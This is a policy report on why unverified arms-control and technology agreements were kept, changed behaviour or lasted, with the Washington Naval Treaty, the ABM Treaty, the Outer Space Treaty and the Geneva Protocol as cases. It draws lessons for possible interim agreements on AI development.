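# Why some arms and technology agreements held up without verification

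## What verification is and which agreements did without it

An arms control agreement is a promise between states not to develop, build, deploy or use certain weapons, or to limit how many they hold. Some agreements provide for inspectors. States have also made many unverified agreements, which give nobody a right to check compliance, or only a very weak one. They have kept some of these for decades, broken others in secret and let others lapse. Scientists who pause a line of research and governments that agree to withhold exports make similar promises, usually with as little checking.

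The subject now has practical importance because agreements on artificial intelligence could be hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a "smart" missile can look the same as a "dumb" one, and that a government could change a weapon's software after inspectors leave. One hoped-for remedy is attestation, in which computing hardware signs a tamper-resistant record of what it has run. An interim AI agreement, one that limits or discloses AI development before attestation is ready to check it, would have to rely on whatever made the older agreements hold up without verification.

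### Watching, checking, judging and enforcing

Monitoring is watching. A seismograph in one country picks up an underground nuclear test in another, and nobody has to agree to it beforehand.

Verification consists of agreed procedures, such as inspections or data exchanges, that parties use to check whether others are keeping a rule. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors were permanently stationed at missile factories. They could X-ray a canister to identify the type of missile inside, but the machine's resolution was set too low to reveal the missile's design.

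Somebody then has to judge compliance, which means behaviour that matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused it. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to run a nationwide missile defence. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site for convenience, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). Soviet officials argued that the radar tracked objects in space, and they proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Both sides accepted that the radar existed but disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it, until the Soviet Union admitted the violation and returned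 to compliance.

Enforcement is the response to a finding of breach, and it can range from a quiet protest to sanctions or withdrawal. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty and, when the violations continued, left the treaty in 2019.

Definitions of verification differ. In the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, "verification" means the political judgement itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, uses the word to cover five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. This report uses the narrower sense of agreed checking, because its subject is what can replace that checking.

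Each of the four activities can fail while the others work. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement and can do little to deter a government that does not mind getting caught. Checking also does not yield certainty. In *Verification*, Krass (1985) gives the example of SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty that forbade changing a missile's throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. He suggests that the techniques of the day might have established a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence.

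Governments therefore accept less than certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States judges verification by whether it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. An agreement can meet that standard with very little checking if a small or brief violation would give the cheater no military advantage.

### From inspectors at the gate to nothing at all

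On-site inspection is the most demanding form of checking. It ranges from permanent posts, through scheduled and short-notice visits, to challenge inspections, which one party requests when it suspects another of a violation. UNIDIR notes that negotiators like to speak of inspection "anytime anywhere" but rarely achieve it, because treaties restrict what inspectors may bring, measure and visit, and a reluctant host can delay them at many points.

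States that will not admit inspectors may still rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used to watch others without their help. UNIDIR concedes that the phrase is also a euphemism for every source of information a government has. The ABM Treaty and the two SALT agreements, which capped long-range nuclear forces in the 1970s, depended on such means, and the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's. A later treaty, START I, obliged each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other side could count what was inside by satellite. Satellites are poor at monitoring underground facilities and small-scale work inside large building complexes. SALT-type treaties are borderline cases of unverified agreements because they protected each side's right to observe from outside but gave it no right to inspect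 on site.

Some agreements require only self-reporting. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty send declarations to the UN Secretary-General and must be open about destroying their stockpiles, but the treaty has no formal inspection regime. Other agreements had no verification regime, including the 1899 Hague ban on expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty.

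States still watch each other under a treaty that has no checks. Krass compares a state under "non-intrusive" monitoring to a householder whose land strangers never set foot on, though they photograph it from the air, monitor his telephone and post, question his visitors and follow his finances. Monitoring that would have happened anyway may explain much of the success of unverified agreements.

### What it means for an agreement to hold up

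Whether the ABM Treaty held up depends on what "held up" means. If it means that nobody broke the rule, the treaty failed, because the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated it, although Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar could have contributed meaningfully to a missile defence. If it means that the rule changed what states did, the answer is unclear, because both governments had already seen how little missile defences offered for their cost. The US Senate had nearly voted to end funding for them years before the signing, and the Soviet Union had cut back its own programme in the late 1960s. If it means that the agreement survived, the treaty held up well for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

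This report uses a separate term for each of these three meanings. An agreement was *kept* if no breach is known. It *changed behaviour* if states, laboratories or companies did something they would not otherwise have done. It *lasted* if the parties continued to treat it as in force.

For the outright bans on gas, blinding lasers, weapons in orbit and biological weapons, the main test below is whether states kept them. This test can miss a secret breach, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was suspected well before it was proved. For supplier clubs, research pauses and AI pledges, the test is whether they changed behaviour, since anyone can keep a promise to do what they were already doing. That test is the hardest to apply because it requires guessing what would have happened without the promise. For the warship treaties and the pauses in nuclear testing, how long the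 agreement lasted matters most.

### Scharre and Lamberth's survey of the record

Scharre and Lamberth, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, collected attempts at arms control from ancient Indian codes against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Their summary table has 44 entries. They call an attempt successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if there were some violations.

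The survey explains the outcomes with two tests. One is desirability, which compares a weapon's military value with its perceived horribleness, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. States have largely given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to their owners. The survey follows the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the main obstacle to controlling it.

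Feasibility requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the ability to comply, some way of seeing whether others comply, and a small enough number of parties. The rules on submarine warfare between the world wars failed because submarines could not safely follow them. They required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to provide for its crew's safety, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable to ramming and gunfire from merchant ships. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference in the cases Scharre and Lamberth examined.

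The survey found that agreements can succeed without a formal verification regime. Success depends on "the ability of states to observe, through any number of means", whether a competitor is complying. The reasoning is based on reciprocity, where each state keeps a rule because the other side would answer a breach in kind. A government can only answer a breach it notices, but it matters little whether it notices through an inspector, a satellite or a naval attaché. For weapons that a state can develop in secret, such as chemical or nuclear weapons, the survey says formal verification may be necessary. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version that Lamberth and Scharre published in 2023, also links formal regimes to weapons of that kind.

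How often did agreements succeed without formal verification? Scharre and Lamberth name eleven modern ones that lacked it or left the watching to the parties themselves. Three of these (SALT I, SALT II and a 2002 US-Russian treaty on warhead numbers) share a single "successful" rating with two inspected treaties, so they cannot enter a clean count. Another, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains four protocols that the survey rates one by one. That leaves eleven separately rated rules:

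- Seven succeeded, fully or for the most part: the bans on expanding bullets, on gas and germ weapons in war, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on blinding lasers, on using the environment as a weapon, on biological weapons, and on nuclear weapons on the seabed.
- Two did worse. The survey calls the limits on incendiary weapons a mixed success and the limits on land mines unsuccessful.
- Two worked for a time. The naval limits were "short lived", and the ABM Treaty succeeded during the Cold War and collapsed afterwards.

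Seven successes out of eleven is a respectable record, but it depends on which treaties are counted and how success is judged. Krass lists the seabed treaty among those that let any party inspect, and excluding it leaves six of ten. The survey also sets no threshold for how many exceptions make an agreement a failure, or how serious they must be. It rates the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", even though one exception was the Soviet Union, one of the two powers whose restraint mattered most.

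Treaties with inspections fare no better in the same table. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty earn the same rating as the Biological Weapons Convention, and the INF Treaty worked during the Cold War and then collapsed. But the score also can't show that inspectors are unnecessary, because governments tend to insist on them where a rival could gain the most by cheating and hide it most easily, so the inspected treaties covered harder cases.

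The land mine rules allowed armies to use mines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, and civilians were dying by the thousands. Many people could see that armies were ignoring the rules, but the rules failed anyway. Scharre and Lamberth blame the type of rule, arguing that in wartime, limits that permit a weapon in some circumstances fail far more easily than complete bans.

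The survey does not cover several relevant promises. These include the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 (a moratorium is an agreed or declared pause, usually meant to be temporary), the parallel cuts in tactical nuclear weapons announced in 1991, and the pledge by governments not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. It also omits two supplier clubs (CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group), the pauses scientists have placed on their own research, and the pledges of AI companies.

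The table below lists the agreements that the survey rates and later sections discuss. Outcomes are as of 2022. "Dual-use" technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones.

| Agreement | Year | What it limited | What checking existed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Size and number of large warships in five navies | None | Lasted 14 years; Japan let it expire |
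| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war | None | Largely kept on the battlefield in World War II |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in space; any weapon on the moon | Viewing of launches, visits to moon installations | Successful |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Most states kept it; the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
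| Australia Group | 1985 | Exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | Members control their own exports | Generally successful, with exceptions |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Exports of missile technology | Members control their own exports | Some success; the spread of drones has strained it |
| Protocol on Blinding Lasers | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | None | Kept; no military has fielded one |
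| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology | Members control their own exports | Some success |

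## When keeping a promise pays without inspectors

Scharre and Lamberth argue that reciprocity keeps states following a rule. If they are right, how closely each state has to watch the other depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A few lines of algebra show this relationship.

### The arithmetic of cheating

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two states have agreed not to build a certain weapon, and one of them is deciding whether to cheat. The agreement is worth b to that state each year, because the rival's restraint saves it money and reduces the danger it faces. Cheating in secret adds g in the year it happens. In any year, the rival detects a breach with probability p. If it does, it ends the deal permanently, and the deal is then worth 0. The state weights next year's benefits by d relative to this year's, so if d is 0.9, a benefit next year counts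 for nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

A state that always complies receives b this year, db next year, d²b the year after and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − d). Everything after the first year comes to db/(1 − d), and a cheater puts that sum at risk. Cheating once brings in g and loses the future of the deal with probability p. Complying therefore pays if

p × db/(1 − d) ≥ g

or, rearranged,

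p ≥ g(1 − d)/(bd).

A state that plans to cheat every year faces the same threshold.

With d at 0.9, the future of the deal is worth 9b. A state with nothing to gain from cheating (g = 0) complies even if nobody is watching. If cheating would double the year's benefit (g = b), an 11 per cent chance of detection each year is enough to deter it, although a persistent cheater would take nine years on average to catch. If g is 5b, the rival needs a 56 per cent chance of detecting cheating each year. If g is above 9b, even certain detection won't deter cheating, because a single year of it gains more than the future of the deal is worth.

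The result is very sensitive to d:

| Gain from cheating | Detection needed, d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| b | 100% | 11% | 1% |
| 5b | Even certainty fails | 56% | 5% |
| 10b | Even certainty fails | Even certainty fails | 10% |

Impatience lowers d, and so does any suspicion that the deal may end for other reasons. A government that expects its rival to walk out next year has little to lose by cheating now.

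Some advantages may be too large for any agreement of this kind to work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would warn each other of large AI training runs. He argues that if a big enough lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no reason to take part, and better monitoring would not give it one.

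A known end date also weakens the incentive to comply. In the final year, a state has no future benefits to lose, so it will cheat if it has anything to gain. Its rival expects this and stops complying too. The final year is then worthless to both, so neither has anything to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal fails from the first day. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, but they still have less to lose as the end approaches. With d at 0.9 and g equal to b, the required chance of detection rises from 11 per cent in an open-ended deal to 17 per cent when ten years remain after the current one, 27 per cent when five remain and 58 per cent when two remain. With one year remaining, even certain detection is not enough. A temporary agreement is safer if both sides expect a renewal or a successor, because they then have future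 benefits to lose.

The model assumes that detection always ends the deal, but governments are often less decisive. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, contends that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements long after opponents have stopped. To the extent that this is right, p must be the chance that the rival both notices a breach and acts on it. A government that acted on half the breaches it found would need to detect twice as many, so the 11 per cent becomes 22 and the 56 per cent becomes 111, which is impossible. The five-year wait before the United States left the INF Treaty partly supports the institute's view, while the Krasnoyarsk dispute is a partial counterexample.

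### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

Governments could raise p by letting inspectors in, but they seldom agree to limit arms at all. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes much of this rarity to what inspectors learn beyond what they came to check.

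In their model one state may arm in secret, and its rival may respond by arming too or by attacking. The two can instead make a "closed" deal, in which the rival relies on its own spies and satellites, or an "open" one with inspections or other cooperation. They show that a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here δ has the same role as d, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting, and the rival can use it to reward compliance. On the right, W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, weighted by the chance that the cheating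 is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the rival detects it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

This condition explains why some limits need less monitoring than others. A cap of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less than a total ban, because one secret bomb shifts the balance of power far more when the legal number is zero. The condition also explains why a skilled state is harder to trust without inspectors, since its secret effort could succeed quickly. Neither model includes false alarms, which would make any deal harder to sustain because a state gains less from complying if its rival may punish it by mistake.

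Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections had no side effects, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This seems to contradict the simple model, in which a large enough g makes cheating worthwhile even when detection is certain, but the two models differ in their timing. In the simple model, the cheater enjoys a full year's gain before the rival reacts. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the periods are short and a perfectly monitored cheater gets no head start, so it does no better than it would have without a deal. Fast detection is therefore valuable because it reduces g as well as raising p.

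Inspections can also make the inspected side less secure. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting side may do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no deal with inspectors is possible.

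Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the war, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. But the Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this trade-off between transparency and security, the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. That is harder to establish, because it assumes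 that Washington wanted Iraq disarmed more than it wanted Saddam gone.

Britain faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1930s. France insisted on inspections with any limit on armies and air forces, because factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft and conscription could swell an army in weeks or months. The British Admiralty objected that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth. In the end, the great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count.

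Negotiators sometimes escape the trade-off by narrowing what an agreement bans. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were at issue because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

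In other cases, states redesign the inspection. The United States opened the INF talks by proposing inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides agreed after American officials proposed access to a single production facility, with a deliberately limited sensor. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could also protect secrets by reporting only whether a state had complied, and attestation would be an attempt to do this in hardware.

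### Twenty-four technologies, sorted by how well they hide

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more an inspection would reveal about other things. They rate integration as high when a technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

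States need more checking when a technology's distinguishability is low, and checking does more harm when its integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expected a "dead zone" for technologies with both traits.

To test this, they listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and compared the list with the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They arrived at 24 technologies. Several changed character over time, so the dataset contains 29 episodes, each rated high or low on both properties.

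| Combination | Episodes | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, early biotechnology | Intrusive inspections or narrow rules; nothing on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
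| Easy to distinguish, highly integrated | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery, lasers | Many agreements, policed by intelligence or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, highly integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, satellites after 1970, modern biotechnology | Almost nothing except the Biological Weapons Convention |

States accepted limits without cooperative monitoring in eight cases, all involving technologies that were easy to distinguish and highly integrated: strategic air defences, conventional explosives, early drones, modern firearms, laser weapons, machine guns, ships and non-strategic submarines. An inspector in a naval shipyard would learn a great deal about ships that no treaty covered. But a battleship doesn't look like a freighter, so the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty could rely on intelligence instead of inspectors.

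Nuclear technology has the opposite trade-off. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and outsiders cannot tell which it is doing. But a country's nuclear plants are isolated from its other forces, so inspectors there learn little about the rest of its military. When West German officials considered inspections in 1967, they worried about losing nuclear industrial secrets but raised no wider military risk.

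A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand, and SALT I followed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, and that the later change was in the rockets. Both developments made cheating more likely to be caught, and the historical record does not clearly separate their effects.

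Satellites became harder to control after the Outer Space Treaty was signed. At the time of signing, American analysts thought they could recognise a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much.

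The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the dead zone. Its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors and because inspections would have had to reach into laboratories and companies all over the world. The United States signed anyway. It had seen little military use in germ weapons, had decided to end its own programme, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few incentives to cheat. In the simple model, American officials took the Soviet gain from cheating, g, to be close to zero, so a low chance of detection, p, would not matter. But g was larger than they assumed. Neither side can observe the other's gain from cheating, and a government that assumes the other side's gain is like its own may badly underestimate how much detection it needs.

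The dataset explains how governments design agreements but does not show whether they kept them, because a treaty that a signatory later broke still counts as an agreement reached. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies themselves, Vaynman helped devise the trade-off theory that the ratings support, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. The list also excludes semiconductors and high-performance computers, which are not weapons. Vaynman and Volpe rate both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and they expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. They left such technologies out partly because no government had seriously tried to limit them, so counting them as failures would have made the theory look better supported than it was.

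### What a good compliance record proves

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether states keep their promises because they made them. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) adopt the working assumption that states have a general propensity to comply, but deny that anyone could measure it. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

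Their reasons for the assumption are mostly about how governments work. Officials don't have time to reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty, so they follow the existing rule unless something has clearly changed. An official who proposes an outright violation has to do a lot of persuading. States also negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and may come to see those interests differently while negotiating. On this view, many breaches are unintentional and happen because the rule was ambiguous, the state lacked the means to carry it out, or economic and social conditions changed. The sensible response is then clearer rules, technical help and more openness, with little reliance on punishment.

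Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this may be because governments choose treaties that are easy to keep. They illustrate this with a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras with less practice chose easier music. Governments likewise rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect everyone to break.

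Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5 per cent. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. States that are unwilling to punish each other can still achieve excellent compliance by signing shallow treaties.

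The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit this description because they required neither side to give up much. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, including those the Soviet Union was still building. SALT II required some cuts but allowed the number of missiles with several independently aimed warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, could rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

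The INF Treaty and the agreements that cut conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons went deeper, and none of them provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like exceptions, but question how deep they really were, since depth is judged against what the Soviet Union would have done without them, and the Soviet system was about to disappear. The objection is reasonable, but it also shows how hard their theory is to refute, because almost any kept promise can look shallow in hindsight. They acknowledge that they cannot directly measure what governments wanted. States can also expect penalties that an agreement does not contain. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads their work as showing that fear of punishment helped to sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement.

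Oil pollution at sea offers a cleaner comparison, because regulators changed the rule while the temptation remained. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and ships discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. These were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost all owners installed them. Scholars on the Chayes side cite this as a success for openness, since a missing tank is far easier to notice than a spill in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. In the simple model, the new rule raised p and made a response to each breach far more likely.

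The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that states write treaties to suit themselves. Chayes and Chayes see this as one reason to expect compliance, while Downs and colleagues see it as the reason compliance proves so little.

The difficulty is greater for unverified agreements because governments choose both which promises to make and which of those to leave unchecked. Vaynman finds that states that believe their interests align can cooperate informally, without monitoring. When political upheaval makes them less sure of each other, they write the understanding down and add light reporting. States that expect cheating either refuse to sign or demand intensive monitoring. The parties to an agreement without inspectors therefore probably saw little to gain from cheating or were confident they would notice it.

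This selection problem affects what we can learn from weapons bans, supplier clubs, scientific pauses and company pledges. No military has fielded a blinding laser, but that would also be true without a ban if armies had no use for one.

Downs and colleagues suggest roughly estimating what a state would have done without a treaty from its position when it signed or the direction in which it had been moving. A government that scrapped existing weapons or stopped a growing programme therefore provides better evidence of a treaty's effect than one that promised to stay where it was. Agreements that survived a later, unforeseen rise in the gain from cheating are more informative still, because the parties could not have taken that temptation into account when deciding what to sign.

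## Rules whose breach is visible: warships, weapons in orbit, gas and blinding lasers

A navy that builds a forbidden battleship needs a large shipyard and several years, so foreign attachés can see the ship under construction and their governments have time to build battleships of their own. The cheater spends more on its fleet but gains no lead over its rivals, so admirals who foresee this have little reason to begin.

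For visibility to replace inspectors, outsiders must notice the activity and recognise it as a breach before the cheater has gained much from it. They also need a response that hurts the cheater, and the will to use it. In wartime the response is usually to do the same thing back. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies at war hold back because they fear reprisals, and that international disapproval does little to restrain them.

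### Battleships, and cruisers that weighed too much

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to spare five victors of the First World War a ruinous arms race. For every 5 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that Britain and the United States could each keep, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. No capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons. Within these limits, Italy reserved the right to divide its total tonnage among ships as it saw fit, according to the treaty text reproduced by ibiblio, an online library.

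According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the treaty, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. Cuts this large suggest that the treaty changed behaviour, although governments short of money might have cancelled some of the ships anyway.

Intelligence services could tell what a shipyard was building and roughly how big the ship would be. Vaynman and Volpe point out that yards built warships to individual designs, with heavy armour, large guns and advanced engines, but built merchant ships using simpler, repetitive steelwork.

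Navies competed instead in heavy cruisers and submarines, which the treaty restricted less. Arms Control Wonk therefore calls the ten-year "naval holiday" in battleship building a fiction. A 1927 conference failed to agree on limits for smaller ships, and the five powers did not extend the system to cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Weight was also harder to observe than numbers. Foreign observers could count ships and guns, but they had to estimate the "standard displacement" that the treaty limited. This was the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship was ever in that condition, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site. The site lists Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits.

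The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* shows how much a navy could hide in this way. The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, but *Gorizia* had a standard displacement of 11,712 tons, about 17 per cent over the limit. A full load added about 2,600 tons. That was more than the 1,712-ton excess, so an observer on shore could easily have mistaken the weight of illegal armour for fuel that the treaty allowed.

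In August 1936, during the Spanish Civil War, an aviation fuel explosion damaged *Gorizia*'s bow, and the ship went to British Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard workers and naval personnel saw that it was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared, according to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a hobbyist's blog. They quietly reported this, but the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome. The blog is a weak source for what Eden did, though the ship's known weight supports the rest of the story. *Gorizia* had already been in service for more than four years and the treaty had only months left to run, so a protest would have done little to protect it.

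Cheating on this scale let a navy give a cruiser thicker armour, but it did not produce a secret battle fleet, the outcome the treaty's negotiators most needed to rule out.

Japan ended the system openly. It had long resented its ratio, and when the powers met in 1935 to renew the treaties, it withdrew from the talks and announced that it would let the treaties expire at the end of 1936. The other governments had plenty of warning but were not very worried. American and British leaders were sure they could win a building race, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The *Los Angeles Times* welcomed such a race, which ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor.

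Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty in 1936, in which they agreed to tell each other about their building programmes in advance. Naval Gazing (2019) explains that "escalator" clauses let them exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did so first. But the threat of a naval race could not restrain Japan, because Japan no longer wanted to avoid one.

### Bombs in orbit, and satellites that might be weapons

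The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It gives no one the right to inspect satellites, and American officials planned to rely on their own intelligence to detect violations.

That was reasonable in the 1960s, when most satellites served one purpose and their behaviour revealed it. Vaynman and Volpe cite spy satellites, which usually had to fly over both poles so that the Earth's rotation would bring new strips of territory beneath them. In 1969 an American analyst showed that published details of a Soviet satellite's orbit and equipment were usually enough to identify its type. A 1966 US intelligence report had concluded that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to hide.

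General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that verification might be difficult, although he too preferred American sensors to international inspections. Countermeasures might have hidden a single bomb in a low orbit. The administration answered that only many bombs would upset the strategic balance, and intelligence officials were more confident of spotting those. Officials had also considered inspecting launches, but feared that the Soviet Union would then demand to inspect the launches of American spy satellites.

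They saw little reason for either side to cheat in any case. Ballistic missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively. A bomb in orbit would have been useful mainly for frightening people, which it could not do if it were kept secret. The superpowers might therefore have kept bombs out of orbit even if neither could watch the other, so the treaty's long success is weaker evidence for the value of visibility than it seems.

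The later talks on anti-satellite weapons are more informative, because both sides wanted such weapons and satellites had become harder to tell apart. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and some Soviet analysts feared it could drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans insisted the shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. They had the same worry about Soviet spacecraft.

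The timing counts against blaming the failure on poor relations between the superpowers, at least for the first round of talks. Those talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979. In the late 1980s they again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons, even though they accepted elaborate inspections of missiles.

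The United States and the Soviet Union showed some restraint over anti-satellite weapons even without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth report that both countries demonstrated such weapons and then cancelled their programmes in the 1980s, and that no country has deployed them widely, although several have tested them by destroying satellites. Such a test can scatter thousands of pieces of debris, some of which stay in orbit for years, so it is much easier to see than a weapon disguised as a repair craft.

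In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from the Earth's surface. A breach would be obvious, but the pledge does not cover spacecraft that could serve either peaceful or military purposes, which are now more common. In 2018, for example, a British project tested a net and a harpoon for clearing debris, and similar equipment could capture a working satellite.

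### Gas between armies that could answer in kind

Outsiders can't easily tell who is making chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, odourless liquids. Vaynman and Volpe add that a chemical plant's exterior may not show what it produces. But once an army uses gas, its enemy soon knows.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states make and stockpile them. A ban on possession needed far more checking, and when governments later negotiated one for chemical weapons, the Western states refused to conclude it without mandatory inspections.

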